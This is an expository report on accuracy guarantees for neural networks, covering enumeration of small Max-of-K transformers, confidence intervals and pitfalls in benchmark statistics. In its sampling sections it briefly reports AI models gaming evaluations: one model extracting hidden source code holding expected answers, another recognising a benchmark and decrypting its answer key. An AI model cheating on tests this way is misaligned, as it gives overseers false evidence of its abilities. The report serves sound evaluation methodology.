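# Worst-case, average-case and sampled guarantees about neural network accuracy

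## What it means to guarantee a network's accuracy

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. Reading the weights rarely reveals how the network will behave on an input that nobody has tried. To judge whether its outputs can be trusted, people can run it on every input, test it on some of them, or reason mathematically from the weights.

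"This network is 99.9% accurate" and "this network never fails on these inputs" are different kinds of claim. Neither has a definite meaning until someone specifies which outputs count as correct and which inputs the network will receive.

### The network, the rule and the inputs

M denotes the trained network and M(x) its output on an input x. M is a fixed function, meaning its weights do not change between evaluation and use. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) need this assumption in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, which studies how an outside auditor can check a company's claims about its own model. In their setting, the model exists before anyone collects the audit data, and nobody alters it afterwards. Otherwise, the owner could retrain the model to answer the audit questions after seeing them.

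Many language models pick their output partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser et al., 2024) treats such a model as a randomized function, whose output on a given input is a random variable. If the random seed is instead counted as part of the input, the model becomes an ordinary function.

The *specification* is the rule that says which outputs count as correct or acceptable for an input. For the Max-of-K network, a small transformer trained to output the largest of K input numbers, the rule can be written in one line. For other tasks, the specification involves a choice. One example from Amit and colleagues is counting the primes up to a given number below a billion. A strict specification accepts only the exact count, while a looser one accepts anything within some margin of it. A network that is always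 off by two would score near zero under the strict specification but perfectly under one with a margin of at least two. In the framework of Couteau and colleagues, the specification can be a written instruction that human raters apply, rather than a computation.

The *input distribution*, D, gives the probabilities with which inputs are drawn. With these pieces in place, *accuracy* is an expected score:

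accuracy = E[f(l, M(x))], with the input x and its correct label l drawn from D,

where f is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, state their theorems in this form, and they point out that f can be any measure of performance for which someone can write a formal specification. Learning theorists usually count errors instead. The "risk" that Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, sets out to bound is the expected loss over D, which for right-or-wrong scoring is one minus the accuracy.

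A network's average accuracy can depend heavily on the input distribution D. Suppose a network recognises pedestrians in every daytime image and in half of the night-time ones. If 5% of the images are taken at night, its accuracy is 97.5%. If half are, its accuracy falls to 75%, with the same weights and the same specification. Algorithm researchers faced this problem long before neural networks became common. *Distributional Analysis* (Roughgarden, 2020) notes that average-case analysis is always relative to a specific probability distribution, and warns that for some problems it encourages overfitting a solution to one distributional assumption.

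### What the guarantee claims

An *average-case guarantee* is a statement about the expected score over D, for instance that accuracy is at least 97%. It applies to the inputs as a population, not to any particular input. Amit and colleagues give the example of a student who asks a language model an algebra question, knowing that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks. The score doesn't guarantee that the model's answer to that question is correct.

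The *failure probability* is the probability that an input drawn from D makes the network violate the specification. Under right-or-wrong scoring with a single specification, this is again one minus the accuracy. In practice, though, accuracy and failure probability tend to be used with different specifications. A medical chatbot's accuracy might count every incomplete answer as wrong, while its failure probability might count only recommendations of a lethal dose, because that is the failure that worries its operator. Knowing accuracy to within one percentage point is usually good enough, but an operator who needs fewer than one lethal recommendation in a million learns almost nothing from an estimate with that margin.

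A *worst-case guarantee* holds for every input in a stated set S. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) writes it as "for all x in S, ψ(M(x))", where M is the network and ψ is the property its output must have. The claim involves no probabilities. S may be a finite list or a continuous region, such as all slight alterations of one photograph. A single counterexample, meaning an input in S whose output violates ψ, makes the claim false.

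### How the claims relate

If there are N equally likely inputs, each error lowers the accuracy by 1/N, so the only possible accuracies are 1, 1 − 1/N, 1 − 2/N and so on down to zero. A guarantee that accuracy is above 1 − 1/N is therefore a guarantee that there are no errors, which makes the average-case claim equivalent to the worst-case claim.

The threshold is very high for any realistic N. With a million inputs, it is 99.9999%. A network with a guaranteed accuracy of 99.9% may still fail on a thousand of those inputs, and the figure doesn't show which thousand or how bad the failures are. They could all be trivial slips, or one could be the lethal dose. The average helps even less if somebody is looking for failures on purpose, because a person who finds one bad input can submit it repeatedly.

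When the inputs are not equally likely, the accuracy threshold for ruling out all errors becomes one minus the probability of the least likely input. If D gives an input probability zero, an error on that input does not affect the network's accuracy. Under the usual distributions over continuous inputs, each individual point has probability zero, so a network can have an accuracy of exactly 100% and still fail at isolated points.

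Deriving an average-case guarantee from a worst-case one is easier than the reverse. If a network is correct on every input in S, and S has 98% of the probability under D, then the network's accuracy under D is at least 98%, even if it is wrong on every other input. If S contains every possible input, the accuracy is 100% under every distribution. Weaker guarantees can also be adapted to a new distribution. Gross and colleagues split the input space into parts and bound the performance on each, so someone using a different distribution can keep the bounds and change only the weight of each part. The resulting overall bound may be weak if the new distribution concentrates on parts where the original bounds were weak.

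### How one establishes it

An accuracy claim can be established in different ways. *Enumeration*, also called brute force, means running the network on every possible input. A *sampled guarantee* is a bound computed from random test inputs, and it holds except with a small stated probability. A *proven bound* follows from the weights by valid reasoning, so an unlucky sample cannot make it fail. Enumeration is also a proof, and Gross and colleagues treat it as one extreme, in which a very long computation gives the exact accuracy. The other extreme is a "null proof", which never examines the network and concludes that accuracy is at least 0%.

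| Claim | Enumeration | Random sample | Proof from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over D | Gives the exact value, if the inputs are few enough to run and D is known | Gives a bound at a stated confidence level | Gives a certain bound, which may be far below the true value |
| Failure probability under D | Gives the exact value, by adding up the probabilities of the failing inputs | Gives an upper bound at a stated confidence level, never as low as zero | Gives an interval certain to contain the true value, possibly a wide one |
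| Correctness on every input in S | Settles the claim either way | Can refute the claim with one failure; cannot establish it | Can establish the claim or produce a counterexample; may also end undecided |

The table separates the kind of claim from the method used to support it, but people often read it along its diagonal, pairing sampling with averages and proof with worst cases. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting of researchers convened around a US National Science Foundation programme, lists worst-case guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and confidence intervals together as types of formal guarantee. The first two are kinds of claim, while a confidence interval is a product of one particular method. The report does make the table's distinction when it notes that a probabilistic property can be checked by either verification or sampling.

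The top right cell holds proofs about averages. Gross and colleagues combine a computation that takes a network's weights and returns a number with a proof that, for any network of the given architecture, this number never exceeds the true expected score. Running the computation on a particular network therefore gives a lower bound on its average accuracy, even if the network makes mistakes and no worst-case claim about it would be true.

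Proofs can also bound the probability of failure. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers inputs disturbed by Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, so methods that need a bounded set of inputs struggle with it. The method divides the input space into boxes and uses a verification program to sort them into those where every output is safe, those where every output is unsafe, and those it cannot yet decide. The probability of each box under the noise is easy to compute. If the probabilities of the safe boxes add up to 0.97 and those of the unsafe boxes to 0.01, the true probability of a safe output is between 0.97 and 0.99. Splitting the undecided boxes narrows this range. *SAVER* (2024), a software toolbox, instead uses sampling to assess whether the output lands in a chosen safe set with at least a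 chosen probability and, if not, how much larger the set would have to be.

The bottom middle cell is asymmetric because one failed test refutes a claim about all the inputs in S, but passed tests prove it only once the tester has enumerated S. Suppose S has a million members and a tester has tried 999,999 of them without a failure. The last one may still fail, which would make the accuracy on S exactly 1 − 1/N, just short of the threshold. The same asymmetry appears when the question is how badly a network can fail. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports how far networks that compute operating settings for electricity grids can break the grid's physical limits. The largest violation on a test set shows that the worst case is at least that bad. The paper's verified bounds put an upper limit on the worst case over the whole continuous range of inputs.

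### What "with 95% confidence" attaches to

Sampled guarantees come with a *confidence level*, the probability, over the random draw of the sample, that the procedure gives a true bound. Its meaning depends on the order of the words "for every" and "with probability". The standard statement runs:

For every network M and every distribution D: with probability at least 95% over the draw of the sample, the computed bound is true.

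Here the accuracy is a fixed, unknown number, and the sample varies. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* quotes the statistician Jerzy Neyman's definition, in which the procedure must succeed at the stated rate whatever the true value is. Once a tester has drawn a sample and computed a bound such as "accuracy is at least 93%", nothing random remains, so the statement is either true or false. The 95% confidence level describes how often the procedure produces true statements. It does not follow that this one has a 95% chance of being true. That conclusion requires further assumptions in the form of a prior distribution, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains.

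Now move "for every network" inside:

With probability at least 95% over the draw of the sample: for every network M in a given collection, the computed bound is true.

A 95% guarantee that covers many networks at once is much stronger than a separate 95% guarantee for each, because the samples that make any of the bounds false must together have a probability of at most 5%. Suppose a company tests twenty networks, each on its own independent sample, with bounds that are each true exactly 95% of the time. The chance that all twenty are true is 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36%. If the networks share one sample, the chance could lie anywhere between zero and 95%, depending on how often the bounds fail on the same samples. A company that then releases the network with the best result favours networks that did well by chance. If it computes each bound at 99.75% confidence instead, all twenty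 are true together with at least 95% probability, since twenty error chances of 0.25% add up to at most 5%.

Training makes the same choice on a far larger scale, because it uses data to select one set of weights from an enormous collection. The doctoral thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses the position of "for every" to show why the ordinary rule for a fixed network fails on the network's own training data. Gorriz likewise adds an explicit penalty to the bound when the same sample is used for fitting and evaluation. Fresh test data avoids the penalty, provided nobody used it to choose the network.

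The order of the quantifiers also matters for models that answer at random. If a model is right with probability 95% on every input, asking it several times and taking the most common answer will fix nearly all the errors. But a model that is right with probability 95% on an input drawn from D could be wrong every time on one input in twenty. Amit and colleagues use both kinds of guarantee in training a model to justify its answers to a checking program. For every input and every wrong answer, the program accepts with at most a small probability, while the model's own success rate holds only for inputs drawn from the distribution.

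### What every method takes as given

Enumeration, sampling and proof all start from a specification, and average-case and sampled guarantees also require a distribution over inputs. None of these methods tests whether the specification or the distribution is the right one.

The specification may be ambiguous. Couteau and colleagues model two evaluators whose scores for the same outputs can differ by any amount on a small share of the distribution and by at most a small amount elsewhere. If they disagree completely on 2% of inputs and by at most 0.01 on the rest, their accuracy figures for the same network can differ by almost three percentage points, and more test data will not shrink that gap. Sometimes the specification is itself a learned model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes proofs that a network withstands realistic changes to its inputs, such as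 those a camera might encounter, where a second network generates the changes. The guarantee's quality then depends on the second network's, and a counterexample may expose a fault in either network.

The distribution is often even harder to specify. For complex systems such as self-driving cars, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) argues that nobody can ever characterise it perfectly, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate on the road. Generated test data may also differ from real data, but a bound on the difference limits the error. If the two distributions differ by at most 0.05 in total variation distance, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than 0.05 between them, then 99% accuracy on generated data implies at least 94% on real data. But someone has to supply the 0.05 bound, which the audit protocols of Couteau and colleagues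 do not certify.

A worst-case claim doesn't depend on how likely each input is, but someone still has to choose the set S by deciding which changes to the input matter. For example, a proof that covers every slight brightening of a photograph doesn't cover fog.

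## Checking every input

Running a network on every possible input is the most direct way to establish a claim about its accuracy, but it only works when there are few possible inputs. Gross and colleagues chose the size of their Max-of-K networks with this limit in mind. Each input number is a whole number from 0 to 63, so K = 4 gives 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Four numbers was the longest input length at which they could feasibly run every input.

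### The Max-of-K networks

A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. These ones have a single layer, which contains one "attention head" and nothing else, and just 8,320 weights. Each network computes its answer in five steps:

1. It replaces each of the four numbers with a list of 32 learned values (a vector) and adds another vector that depends on the number's position in the sequence.
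2. It multiplies these vectors by learned matrices to produce a "query", a "key" and a "value" for each position.
3. It compares the query from the last position with all four keys. The better a key matches, the larger the share of attention its position receives. The shares add up to 1.
4. It averages the four values using these shares, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the last position's vector.
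5. A final matrix turns the sum into 64 scores, one for each possible answer. The answer with the highest score is the output.

The networks learned during training to pick out the largest number, which this design does not do by itself. They give much more attention to larger numbers and copy whichever number receives the most.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks, each from a different random seed. Each training run used 384,000 random sequences, so at least 97.7% of the possible inputs never appeared in it. They then ran every network on every input. The average accuracy was 0.9992, or about 13,000 wrong answers per network. The standard deviation between networks was 0.0015, or about 25,000 inputs, which is possible only if at least one network made several times the average number of errors.

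### What a complete table of answers provides

Enumeration produces a table that lists each input with the network's answer. For a Max-of-4 network, the answers fit in 17 megabytes.

The accuracy computed from this table is exact because it covers every input rather than a selection that might be unrepresentative. It remains exact even though some of the inputs were also in the training data.

Checking every input also gives the full list of errors. An operator can see whether the wrong answers are off by one or by fifty, and can settle a worst-case claim about any subset of the inputs by looking up the results for that subset. If the definition of a correct answer changes, the operator can rescore the stored answers without rerunning the network.

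Finally, the table gives the accuracy under any other distribution over the same inputs. Suppose a network is wrong on all 2,401 sequences that contain only numbers below 7. Those errors lower its accuracy by 0.014 percentage points when all sequences are equally likely, but its accuracy is zero for a user whose numbers are always below 7. Errors on small numbers are plausible, because Gross and colleagues found that the component that copies a number to the output is unreliable below about 7. A training set of 384,000 random sequences contains only about 55 of these sequences.

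### Why enumeration is a proof

Enumeration counts the correct answers and divides by the number of inputs. When all inputs are equally likely, this is the definition of accuracy, so the computed number never exceeds the true accuracy.

Almost all of the proof's length is computation. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the FLOPs its computation requires, and enumeration is by far the longest of the 102 proof strategies they compare. The shorter strategies handle many inputs at once but prove a weaker bound on accuracy.

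Enumeration also explains very little. The slide deck *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability* describes a record of the network's computation on all relevant inputs as completely faithful but useless for many applications. Such a record shows which inputs the network gets wrong, but not why. The table for one of the 151 networks gives no certainty about the other 150, or about the same network after another hour of training.

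### What it costs

Enumeration takes as many FLOPs as one forward pass times the number of inputs. Multiplying a vector of 32 values by a 32-by-32 matrix takes 1,024 multiplications and almost as many additions, or about 2,048 FLOPs. The FLOPs for the other steps can be counted the same way. Standard transformer code computes scores at all four positions, but only those at the last position matter here, so the table below shows the count with and without the unnecessary work.

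| Step | FLOPs, all four positions | FLOPs, last position only |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the position vectors | 128 | 128 |
| Queries | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Keys and values | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Attention shares and averaging | about 2,100 | about 530 |
| Output matrix and addition | 8,320 | 2,080 |
| Scores for the 64 answers | 16,384 | 4,096 |
| Total | about 51,500 | about 25,300 |

Across 16,777,216 inputs, the larger total is about 9 × 10¹¹ FLOPs. A processor that sustains ten billion FLOPs per second would finish in about a minute and a half.

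The published figures for the whole enumeration differ. In a July 2024 version of their paper, Gross and colleagues put it at 8.76 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, which is within 2% of the count above and rounds to 2⁴⁰. The table in the final version lists 2⁴⁷, roughly 160 times as many, or about 8.4 million FLOPs per input, although the network and the number of inputs are the same. Gross and colleagues got their figures by having software add up the operations in their code, and the reason for the increase is unclear. Since the lower figure matches a count made directly from the architecture, this report assumes from here on that a forward pass takes about 50,000 FLOPs and the enumeration about 2⁴⁰.

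### How quickly it becomes impossible

Each additional number in the sequence multiplies the number of inputs by 64, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle fewer than two additional numbers. Better programming doesn't help much more. Before the attention shares are applied, a number's possible contribution to the 64 scores depends only on the number and its position. A program can compute these contributions once, along with the possible attention scores, and reuse them for every input. That reduces the computation per input from about 50,000 FLOPs to roughly 600, so checking K = 5 takes about as much computation as K = 4 did before.

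The next table gives the compute needed for several kinds of input, without that saving. The times assume a machine that performs 10¹⁸ FLOPs per second, roughly the speed of the largest scientific supercomputers. Except in the Max-of-K rows, the table assumes a forward pass takes 50,000 FLOPs.

| Input | Number of possible inputs | FLOPs to enumerate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers to add modulo 113 | 12,769 | 6 × 10⁸ | under a nanosecond |
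| Max-of-4 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 9 × 10¹¹ | under a microsecond |
| One 32-bit floating-point number | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.2 milliseconds |
| Max-of-10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 × 10²³ | 2 days |
| Two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 9 × 10²³ | 11 days |
| Max-of-20 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 4 × 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁶ years |
| Ten tokens from a 50,000-word vocabulary | 10⁴⁷ | 5 × 10⁵¹ | 10²⁶ years |
| A 28-by-28 greyscale image, 8 bits per pixel | 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | 10¹⁸⁹³ | 10¹⁸⁶⁷ years |

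For K = 20, Gross and colleagues report 2¹⁴⁸ FLOPs, about a thousand times the table's figure of roughly 2¹³⁸. The difference doesn't matter in practice, because even the lower figure would take the machine nearly a million times the age of the universe. At that length they instead estimated the networks' accuracy from samples, and got an average of 0.995.

The row for ten tokens greatly understates the computation required, because no useful language model runs on 50,000 FLOPs. A model with a billion weights needs around 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs for ten tokens, so the enumeration would take 400,000 times as much computation. Shrinking the image doesn't make enumeration feasible either, since even a 4-by-4 greyscale icon has 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible versions.

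### How enumeration goes wrong

When the input is a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, a tester cannot run every possible value. A tester can try a fine grid of values, but the network may still fail between two grid points. Ruling that out requires a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the grid points are 0.001 apart and the output changes by at most 100 per unit of input. Every input is then within 0.0005 of a grid point, so its output is within 0.05 of a checked output. If every checked output is acceptable by a margin of more than 0.05, the network never fails between the grid points. This proof covers whole regions of inputs, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of input quantities.

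Gross and colleagues point out that exact averages over infinitely many inputs are sometimes computable in principle, if the input space is compact (roughly, bounded and including its edges) and the probability density is computable. They rely on a theorem about integrating computable functions, which are always continuous on the real numbers. But a right-or-wrong score jumps wherever the network's answer changes from correct to incorrect, so those boundaries would need separate treatment.

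Testing only one ordering of each combination of four numbers would reduce 16,777,216 inputs to 766,480, but this is valid only with a proof that the untested orderings do no worse than the tested ones. The largest number doesn't depend on the order, but the network's answer may, because a Max-of-4 network adds a different vector at each position and takes its query from the last one. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on the positions of the numbers being compared, average accuracy moved from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The effect is tiny, but it means that position influences some answers, so a tester who ran only sorted sequences could miss errors that occur in other orders. In a network without position vectors, the first three numbers would be provably interchangeable and 2,928,640 inputs would be enough, at least in exact arithmetic.

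Computers round after each floating-point operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add the same numbers in different orders, so a network can give different answers on two machines when its top two scores are nearly tied. Strictly speaking, enumeration therefore establishes the network's accuracy only on the machine used for the check.

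The tester can limit this problem by recording the gap between the top two scores for every input. If no score differs by more than δ between the two machines, an answer can change only where the gap is at most 2δ. If 50 inputs have gaps that small, the accuracy on the second machine is within 0.0003 percentage points of the measured accuracy, but a claim that the network never fails could still be false there. This argument also requires a proof that δ bounds the score differences. Gross and colleagues face a similar problem because their shorter proofs use real numbers, while the networks run on rounded ones. They expect existing verification methods to be able to bound the difference, but leave that to future work.

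## Estimating average accuracy from a random sample

A Max-of-20 network has 64²⁰ possible inputs, too many to test, but running it on twenty thousand random ones takes under a second. The fraction it gets right is probably close to its true accuracy, and probability theory bounds the likely difference.

### The procedure

The order of the steps matters, because a tester who has already seen results may make later choices that favour the network.

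1. Fix the network, including any settings that affect its answers.
2. Fix the specification, including the scoring of awkward cases. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR found that the overall result depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.
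3. Fix the input distribution D and a way to draw from it. For a Max-of-K network, a random number generator is enough. For a chatbot, the tester might pick conversations at random from its logs.
4. Choose the confidence level and the sample size, n.
5. Draw n inputs independently from D, run the network on each and count the errors.
6. Report n, the number of errors and an interval for the accuracy.

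Developers sometimes don't report the number of test items, which readers need to compute a confidence interval. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, omits this number for an internal hallucination benchmark.

The tester must draw the inputs independently of the network, but the sample may include inputs that occurred in training. Up to 2.3% of all Max-of-4 inputs did, so a random sample of 18,000 could contain about 400 of them. Removing them would give an estimate for a slightly different distribution.

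Fixing n in advance prevents a tester from stopping when the results happen to look good. Suppose a network fails on 1.1% of inputs, and a tester plans to announce that it fails on at most 1% if 300 tests produce no failures. The chance of this false announcement is 3.6%. If the tester dismisses each batch containing a failure as a fluke and starts again, the chance of making the announcement within ten batches is about 31%.

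### Hoeffding's inequality

Let p be the true accuracy and p̂ the share of correct answers in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality states that

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The left side is the probability that the estimate is off by ε or more. To keep it below δ, the tester needs n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples. For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so n = 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400.

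The proof shows where independence comes in. Write Z₁ to Zₙ for the individual scores, each 0 or 1. For any positive number s, Markov's inequality gives

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−snε) × E[e^(s(Z₁−p))] × … × E[e^(s(Zₙ−p))].

The expectation splits into this product because the draws are independent. Each factor is at most e^(s²/8) for any score between 0 and 1, so the whole bound is at most e^(−snε + ns²/8). This is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same argument covers estimates that are too low, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

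Halving the margin of error quadruples the required sample size, while raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% only about doubles it, to 38,000. The inequality also applies when answers can earn partial credit, as long as every score lies between 0 and 1.

Its weakness is that it allows for the worst possible p, 50%, where scores vary most. With 10,000 samples, the margin is 1.36 points whether the network gets 5,000 wrong or eight.

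### The exact binomial interval

When each test is scored right or wrong, the number of errors in n independent tests follows a binomial distribution that depends only on n and the true error rate q. The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval uses that distribution directly.

Suppose a tester finds 8 errors in 10,000 samples, as expected from a Max-of-4 network of average accuracy. The upper limit for the error rate q is about 0.158%, the rate at which 8 or fewer errors would occur with probability 2.5%. The lower limit is about 0.035%, the rate at which 8 or more errors would occur with probability 2.5%. The accuracy is therefore between about 99.84% and 99.97% at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives a weaker lower bound of 98.56% from the same data.

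The interval lies entirely below the true error rate only when the sample contains unusually few errors for that rate, and entirely above it only when the sample contains unusually many. Each of these happens with a probability of at most 2.5%. Since error counts are whole numbers, the two probabilities usually add up to less than 5%, so the actual confidence tends to be somewhat above 95%.

### When the sample contains no errors

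If the network fails with probability p on each draw (p now stands for the failure probability), the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, after n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure probability is at most 3/n. This holds for every n because the chance of passing all n tests with failure probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which never exceeds e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is just under 5%. Passing 300 tests without a failure gives a limit of 1%, and passing 10,000 gives 0.03%. A limit of one in a million would take three million tests without a failure, so rare failures need separate treatment.

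The rule of three puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side, whereas the exact interval above puts 2.5% on each. If a tester switches to the rule only after seeing no errors, the confidence level can fall to about 94%. Choosing a one-sided limit before seeing the results avoids this.

### Why the size of the problem does not matter

None of these formulas includes the number of weights or possible inputs. For a given accuracy, the error count has the same distribution for a network with 8,320 weights as for one with a trillion. The only difference is that each test of the larger network takes more computation.

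| | Max-of-4 | Max-of-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 1.3 × 10³⁶ |
| FLOPs to enumerate them | 9 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁴¹ |
| Samples for a one-point margin at 95% confidence | 18,400 | 18,400 |
| FLOPs to run the sample | 9 × 10⁸ | 5.5 × 10⁹ |

For K = 4, sampling takes about 1/900 as much computation as enumeration, but there is little reason to sample because enumeration takes only a minute and a half and leaves no uncertainty. For K = 20, sampling takes six times as much computation as for K = 4 because the sequences are longer, but an ordinary processor still finishes in about half a second.

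### Choosing a network with the test set

All of this assumes that the test data played no part in choosing the network. Suppose ten versions of a model each have a true accuracy of 80%, and a developer tests each on its own random sample of 500 questions. On average, the best of the ten scores will be almost 83%. Fortune describes a known industry practice, "benchmaxxing", in which developers re-run evaluations under different conditions to maximise their scores.

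Hoeffding's inequality can account for choosing among several networks if the developer lists the candidates before looking at the test data. Covering all m candidates at once takes ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²) samples. For a one-point margin at 95% confidence, this is about 33,400 samples for twenty candidates and about 88,000 for a million, less than five times as many as for a single network.

Developers often try a change, keep it if the test score rises, and then try another. Twenty such decisions can lead to 2²⁰, or about a million, different final networks. A sample of 88,000 is therefore still enough, provided the developer learns nothing from the test set except twenty yes-or-no answers. If the developer reads the individual errors and fixes them, this limit on the number of possible networks no longer applies, and the developer needs new test data.

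### Leaked and correlated questions

The BrowseComp benchmark tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers leak onto public websites through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where a model may come across them during the test. It also reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

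If 10% of the questions have leaked and a model gets all of those right, a true accuracy of 60% looks like 64%. Adding more questions from the same source makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this error. The error can't exceed the share of leaked questions, so a tester who can bound that share can widen the interval by that bound.

Correlated questions cause a different problem. They need not push the score up or down, but they contain less information than their number suggests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examines this for language models, whose developers had mostly reported question-and-answer scores without any measure of uncertainty. Miller's starting point is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. For right-or-wrong scores with an average of s̄, it is

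SE = √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n),

and s̄ ± 1.96 × SE is an approximate 95% interval.

This formula fails when questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, because a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's correction, taken from the social sciences, multiplies the deviations from the average score for each pair of questions in the same group and adds these products to the variance. This increases the variance when the model tends to get grouped questions right or wrong together. If the questions in a group are always all right or all wrong, each group counts as a single question.

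On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the corrected standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points instead of 0.44. The questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones would. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for Llama 3 on reading comprehension are probably too narrow.

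The correction requires knowing which questions belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) instead groups prompts by clustering their embeddings, which are numerical representations of their content.

### Normal approximations on small samples

The interval s̄ ± 1.96 × SE relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores is roughly normally distributed. The interval is unreliable when there are few questions, and especially when there are few errors. For example, a model with 95% accuracy has a 46% chance of answering all of 15 questions correctly. In that case s̄ is 1 and the standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 100%, whereas the exact method gives an interval from 78% to 100%.

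The bootstrap, another popular method, fails for the same reason. It draws many new samples from the observed scores and measures how much their averages vary. If all 15 observed answers are correct, every new sample is also all correct, so the averages don't vary at all.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) measured how often 95% intervals for right-or-wrong scores contain the true value:

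| Method | 15 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 91.4% |
| t-interval (a normal-style interval with a small-sample correction) | 72.2% | 91.4% |
| Wilson interval | 95.6% | 94.6% |

On data from real evaluations with 15 questions, the first two methods did better, at about 86%, but that was still well below 95%. The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but it computes the standard error from each candidate accuracy p instead of the observed accuracy p̂. It includes every p for which |p̂ − p| is at most 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 15 correct answers out of 15, this gives 80% to 100%. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for large evaluations, uses Wilson intervals for accuracy because they work better for scores near 0 and 1.

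Miller recommends the central limit theorem for large evaluations and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in most of them. That advice is compatible with these results, since several of the benchmarks in question have thousands of items. The title of a May 2025 position paper warns against using the theorem with fewer than a few hundred items. The number of errors also matters. A model with 99% accuracy makes only one or two errors on HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems. The exact interval works in all these cases and takes no extra computation, so there is little reason to use a normal approximation for a single accuracy figure.

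### Wrong labels

The correct answers for Max-of-K come from a one-line computation, but people label most datasets and sometimes make mistakes. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect network scores about 99%. With 10,000 questions, the exact confidence interval is roughly 98.8% to 99.2%, which excludes the network's true accuracy of 100%.

Measured accuracy can differ from true accuracy, in either direction, by as much as the share of test labels that are wrong. A network trained on labels from the same annotators may have learned their mistakes, which the test then counts as correct. Testers often recheck the items that a network got "wrong", but this finds only the wrong labels that lowered its score. To find those that raised it, they also need to recheck a random sample of the items it got "right".

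### Randomness in the answers

The intervals remain valid when the network's answers are random, provided the tester draws questions independently and asks each one once. The scores are still independent, and the intervals apply to accuracy averaged over both questions and attempts. It is a mistake to ask each question ten times and treat the answers as if they came from ten independent questions.

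Attempting each question more than once reduces the variance of the average score, but only up to a limit. Let V be the variance of the model's success rate between questions, and W the average variance between attempts at the same question. Miller shows that with K attempts at each of n questions, the variance of the average score is (V + W/K)/n. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Making four attempts per question instead of one then halves the variance, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Using the same total number of attempts to try four times as many questions once each would cut it by three quarters.

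In this example, V is one third of the total variance for a single attempt. That fraction is the intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses to measure how inconsistent AI agents are.

Some testers remove the randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always gives its most probable answer. Miller advises against this unless the model will also be used at temperature zero. Suppose a model's success rates on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between one third and 1. Its average accuracy is two thirds. At temperature zero, its accuracy rises to three quarters, because it then correctly answers exactly those questions on which its success rate was above one half, and these make up three quarters of the set.

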